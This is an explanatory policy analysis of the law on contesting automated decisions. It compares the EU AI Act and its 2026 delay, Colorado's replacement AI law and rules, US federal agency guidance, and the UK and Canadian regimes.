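The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties at earlier stages for systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists uses such as hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. For these systems, Chapter III requires risk management, suitable training data, logging and human oversight. Some operators must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using a system.

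Most of this was due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, came into force six days earlier and moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028. The legislators said they delayed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

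The delay may last longer for systems already on the market. If a developer has lawfully put at least one unit on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A bank could therefore buy an old scoring system in 2028 and use it for years. The 2024 Act gave systems intended for public authorities a separate deadline of 2 August 2030, even if their design stayed the same.

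Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person the right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It applies when an operator relies on a high-risk system's output and the person believes the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right still applies when a human makes the final decision, as with the loan officer who sometimes lends at a credit score of 575. However, it doesn't entitle her to have the decision changed, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same explanation.

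It is unclear when people can start using this right, and a court may have to decide. According to the omnibus, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which suggests that the right has applied since August 2026. But the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in Section 1, so a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Annex III already names credit scoring.

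The European Union made some smaller changes in the omnibus that affect later challenges:

- Developers and operators may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias if strictly necessary and with safeguards. For operators this is a permission and not a duty.
- Organisations must support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.
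- A developer that decides its listed system is not high-risk must still document why and register it publicly, with a shorter form.
- Public bodies that protect fundamental rights ask the AI regulator for a system's documents, and the regulator must respond without undue delay. They keep any powers they have under other laws to ask a company directly.

None of this changed Article 22 of the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission separately proposed rewriting the Article's opening so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The right to contest in Article 22(3) would remain. The omnibus amends the AI Act and laws on aviation and machinery, so the change to Article 22 needs its own approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

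### Colorado's two Acts

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The legislature first postponed it from February to June 2026, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it on 9 April 2026. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) describes xAI's constitutional claims that the law compelled speech, regulated business outside Colorado, was too vague, and treated people unequally.

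The US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. It objected that the law required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination but exempted efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026).

Legislators introduced a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the House passed it by 57 votes to 6 and the Senate approved the final version by 34 to 1. The governor signed it on 14 May.

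| | 2024 Act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Required | Dropped, though other discrimination law still applies |
| Risk-management programme | Required | Dropped |
| Impact assessment | Every year | Dropped |
| Review of systems in use | Every year | Dropped |
| Notice before a decision | Required | Kept |
| Information after an adverse decision | Required | Within 30 days |
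| Correction of wrong data | Required | Kept |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Records | Three years for impact assessments | Three years for records showing compliance |

Davis Polk (2026) describes the new law as "decidedly narrower". The change to the human review requirement could matter a lot, because having a person reread a file is almost always technically feasible but may not be commercially reasonable.

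A Colorado lender can give the advance notice through a prominent link on its website. If it refuses the loan applicant on 1 March 2027, it must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language by 31 March, and tell her how to find out more. If she asks, it must name the software, its version and its developer, and list the types and sources of data used, as far as the developer has supplied this information. She may learn from this that a credit bureau reported her debts.

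She can then have the stranger's debt removed. But the Act does not require companies to correct scores or predictions, so her score of 0.73 and the refusal may both stand unless the lender also reviews the decision. If the lender refuses, she can't sue under the Act. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and until 2030 he must give the company 60 days to fix any violation he thinks can be fixed, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

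The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the 2026–27 budget year, assuming that it would need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee. The law applies for only half of that year, but that is still very little money for supervising lenders, employers, landlords and schools across a state.

### Who is outside the Colorado Act

The Act's exemptions leave several of the people discussed so far without the review right. The Act exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, except as employers, so the right generally does not apply to health insurers' decisions about patients. The woman who needs a spinal injection could not rely on it. Other insurers are exempt if they are subject to an existing state law on algorithms and unfair discrimination.

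The Act lists public benefits among the decisions it covers. But according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the Department of Law said in an October letter that the Act does not apply to state and local governments, and only encouraged them to comply voluntarily. A private company that decides who qualifies for a benefit might still be covered.

The Act also excludes fraud prevention. A system like Michigan's MiDAS, run by a state agency to find fraud, would probably be outside the Act on both grounds, though due process would still apply.

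### The attorney general's rules and the lawsuit

The attorney general's department published draft rules in August 2026. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) explained that companies would have to give the principal reasons for an adverse outcome, which the Act itself doesn't require. A revised draft in October would have required companies to disclose the score, name any factor that automatically disqualified the person, and say what information was missing, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026). Companies would also have had to suspend the adverse outcome, where possible, while correcting the data.

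The department adopted its rules on 19 November, and they become final 20 days after publication. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that whether a review is commercially reasonable depends on factors such as the possible harm to the person, the cost, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A company that refuses a review must support its refusal with specific evidence. This closes part of the gap in the Act, because a lender can't simply tell the applicant that reviews are expensive.

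The lawsuit could still stop the law or delay its enforcement. An April court order gives xAI 28 days after the rules are adopted to ask for an injunction and bars the attorney general from enforcing the Act until 14 days after the court rules on that request, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). Counted from 19 November, the 28 days end on 17 December, though xAI may decide not to file.

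Its original complaint would need rewriting in any case, because the claims about discrimination concerned definitions and duties that the legislature has since removed. The argument that companies should not have to disclose information against their will could still apply to the new notices, but these describe one company's own decision and seem easier to defend.

### Appeals against US federal agencies

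President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to detailed instructions for federal agencies. *Contestability* quotes guidance from that period that required agencies to offer timely human consideration through a "fallback and escalation system" where practicable. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 and three days later issued his own, which aimed to remove barriers to AI development. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced the old instructions with memorandum M-25-21.

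The new memorandum kept more of the lifecycle duties than the change in policy might suggest. It calls AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people. For such systems, agencies had a year to introduce testing before use, impact assessments, monitoring, staff training, human oversight, appeals, and consultation with users and the public. An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

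Agencies must give affected people access to timely human review and a chance to appeal negative effects, when appropriate. The appeals process can be an existing one, and it should not burden people unnecessarily. The memorandum sets no deadline for an answer and no standard for the reviewer. It also dropped the earlier instruction to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision. Benefit statutes and due process often require notice of the decision, but not necessarily notice that software influenced it. People who don't know that software was involved are unlikely to ask for the right evidence.

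The memorandum applies to federal agencies, not states, so it would not have covered the Arkansas home-care algorithm or MiDAS. It also gives individuals no clear right to sue an agency that ignores it.

### The UK and Canada

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. Organisations may now make fully automated decisions in many more circumstances, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A decision is fully automated if no person was meaningfully involved, which should prevent a company from escaping the rules by having someone click "approve". After a decision, organisations must still give the person affected information about it and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it.

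Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires more before a system is used. A federal department must first answer a public questionnaire about the system, and the answers place it at one of four impact levels. The requirements increase with the level, and at the two highest a person must make the final decision. Departments must also explain decisions, tell people how to challenge them and keep checking the results. Because the directive is government policy and not a statute, enforcement is mostly up to the government itself.

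### Whether to regulate the lifecycle or the decision

Colorado and the UK have both moved towards regulating individual decisions, and there are practical reasons for this. Sending a letter or making a correction requires no technical standard, whereas the EU had to delay its lifecycle duties for Annex III systems by 16 months because the standards were not ready. Impact assessments can become paperwork that nobody reads. A duty to prevent discrimination across a whole system is also harder to define than a duty to send a notice within 30 days, and much of the constitutional challenge in Colorado was to the discrimination duty.

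A narrower law does not necessarily end the dispute, though. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) also objected to the October draft of Colorado's rules. He argued that parts of it went beyond the statute or were not feasible, and that the department had published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs. He asked for at least 12 months after the final rules, a grace period, or staged deadlines. The complaint about timing is reasonable, since the department adopted the rules only six weeks before the Act applies. The department's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" may reassure businesses somewhat, but it isn't binding. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer and children's organisations asked for stronger rules at the same hearing.

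The main argument against the shift is that rights at the point of decision depend on earlier work, such as the choice of model. Colorado requires developers to give operators the information they need for their disclosures, but lets developers withhold some of it if they say they are doing so. The state's Act does not require anyone to choose a model that people can explain, or to test whether people can successfully challenge the model's results.

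Errors that nobody challenges are a larger problem, because a law that relies mainly on individual requests leaves most of them unexamined. When Colorado agreed in April to delay enforcement of the 2024 Act, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, argued that the state should keep the law's basic protections against opaque and unaccountable systems (Colorado Politics, *Colorado's unprecedented AI law can't be enforced yet, judge rules*, 2026).

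Colorado's loss is easy to overstate, because the 2024 Act was mostly about discrimination and companies would have assessed their own systems. A miscoded rule that wrongly refused people of every group at the same rate could have gone undetected through several annual assessments. Kaminski and Urban's view that individual rights should be added to systemic duties fits the evidence on errors better than relying on either alone. Colorado could adopt a modest version by keeping the present rights and requiring large operators to recheck a random sample of adverse decisions each year.

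From January 2028, the attorney general must report annual figures on the enforcement actions he has brought under the Act and the chances he has given to fix violations. The Act doesn't require anyone to report how many people asked for a review, how many got one, or how many decisions changed.
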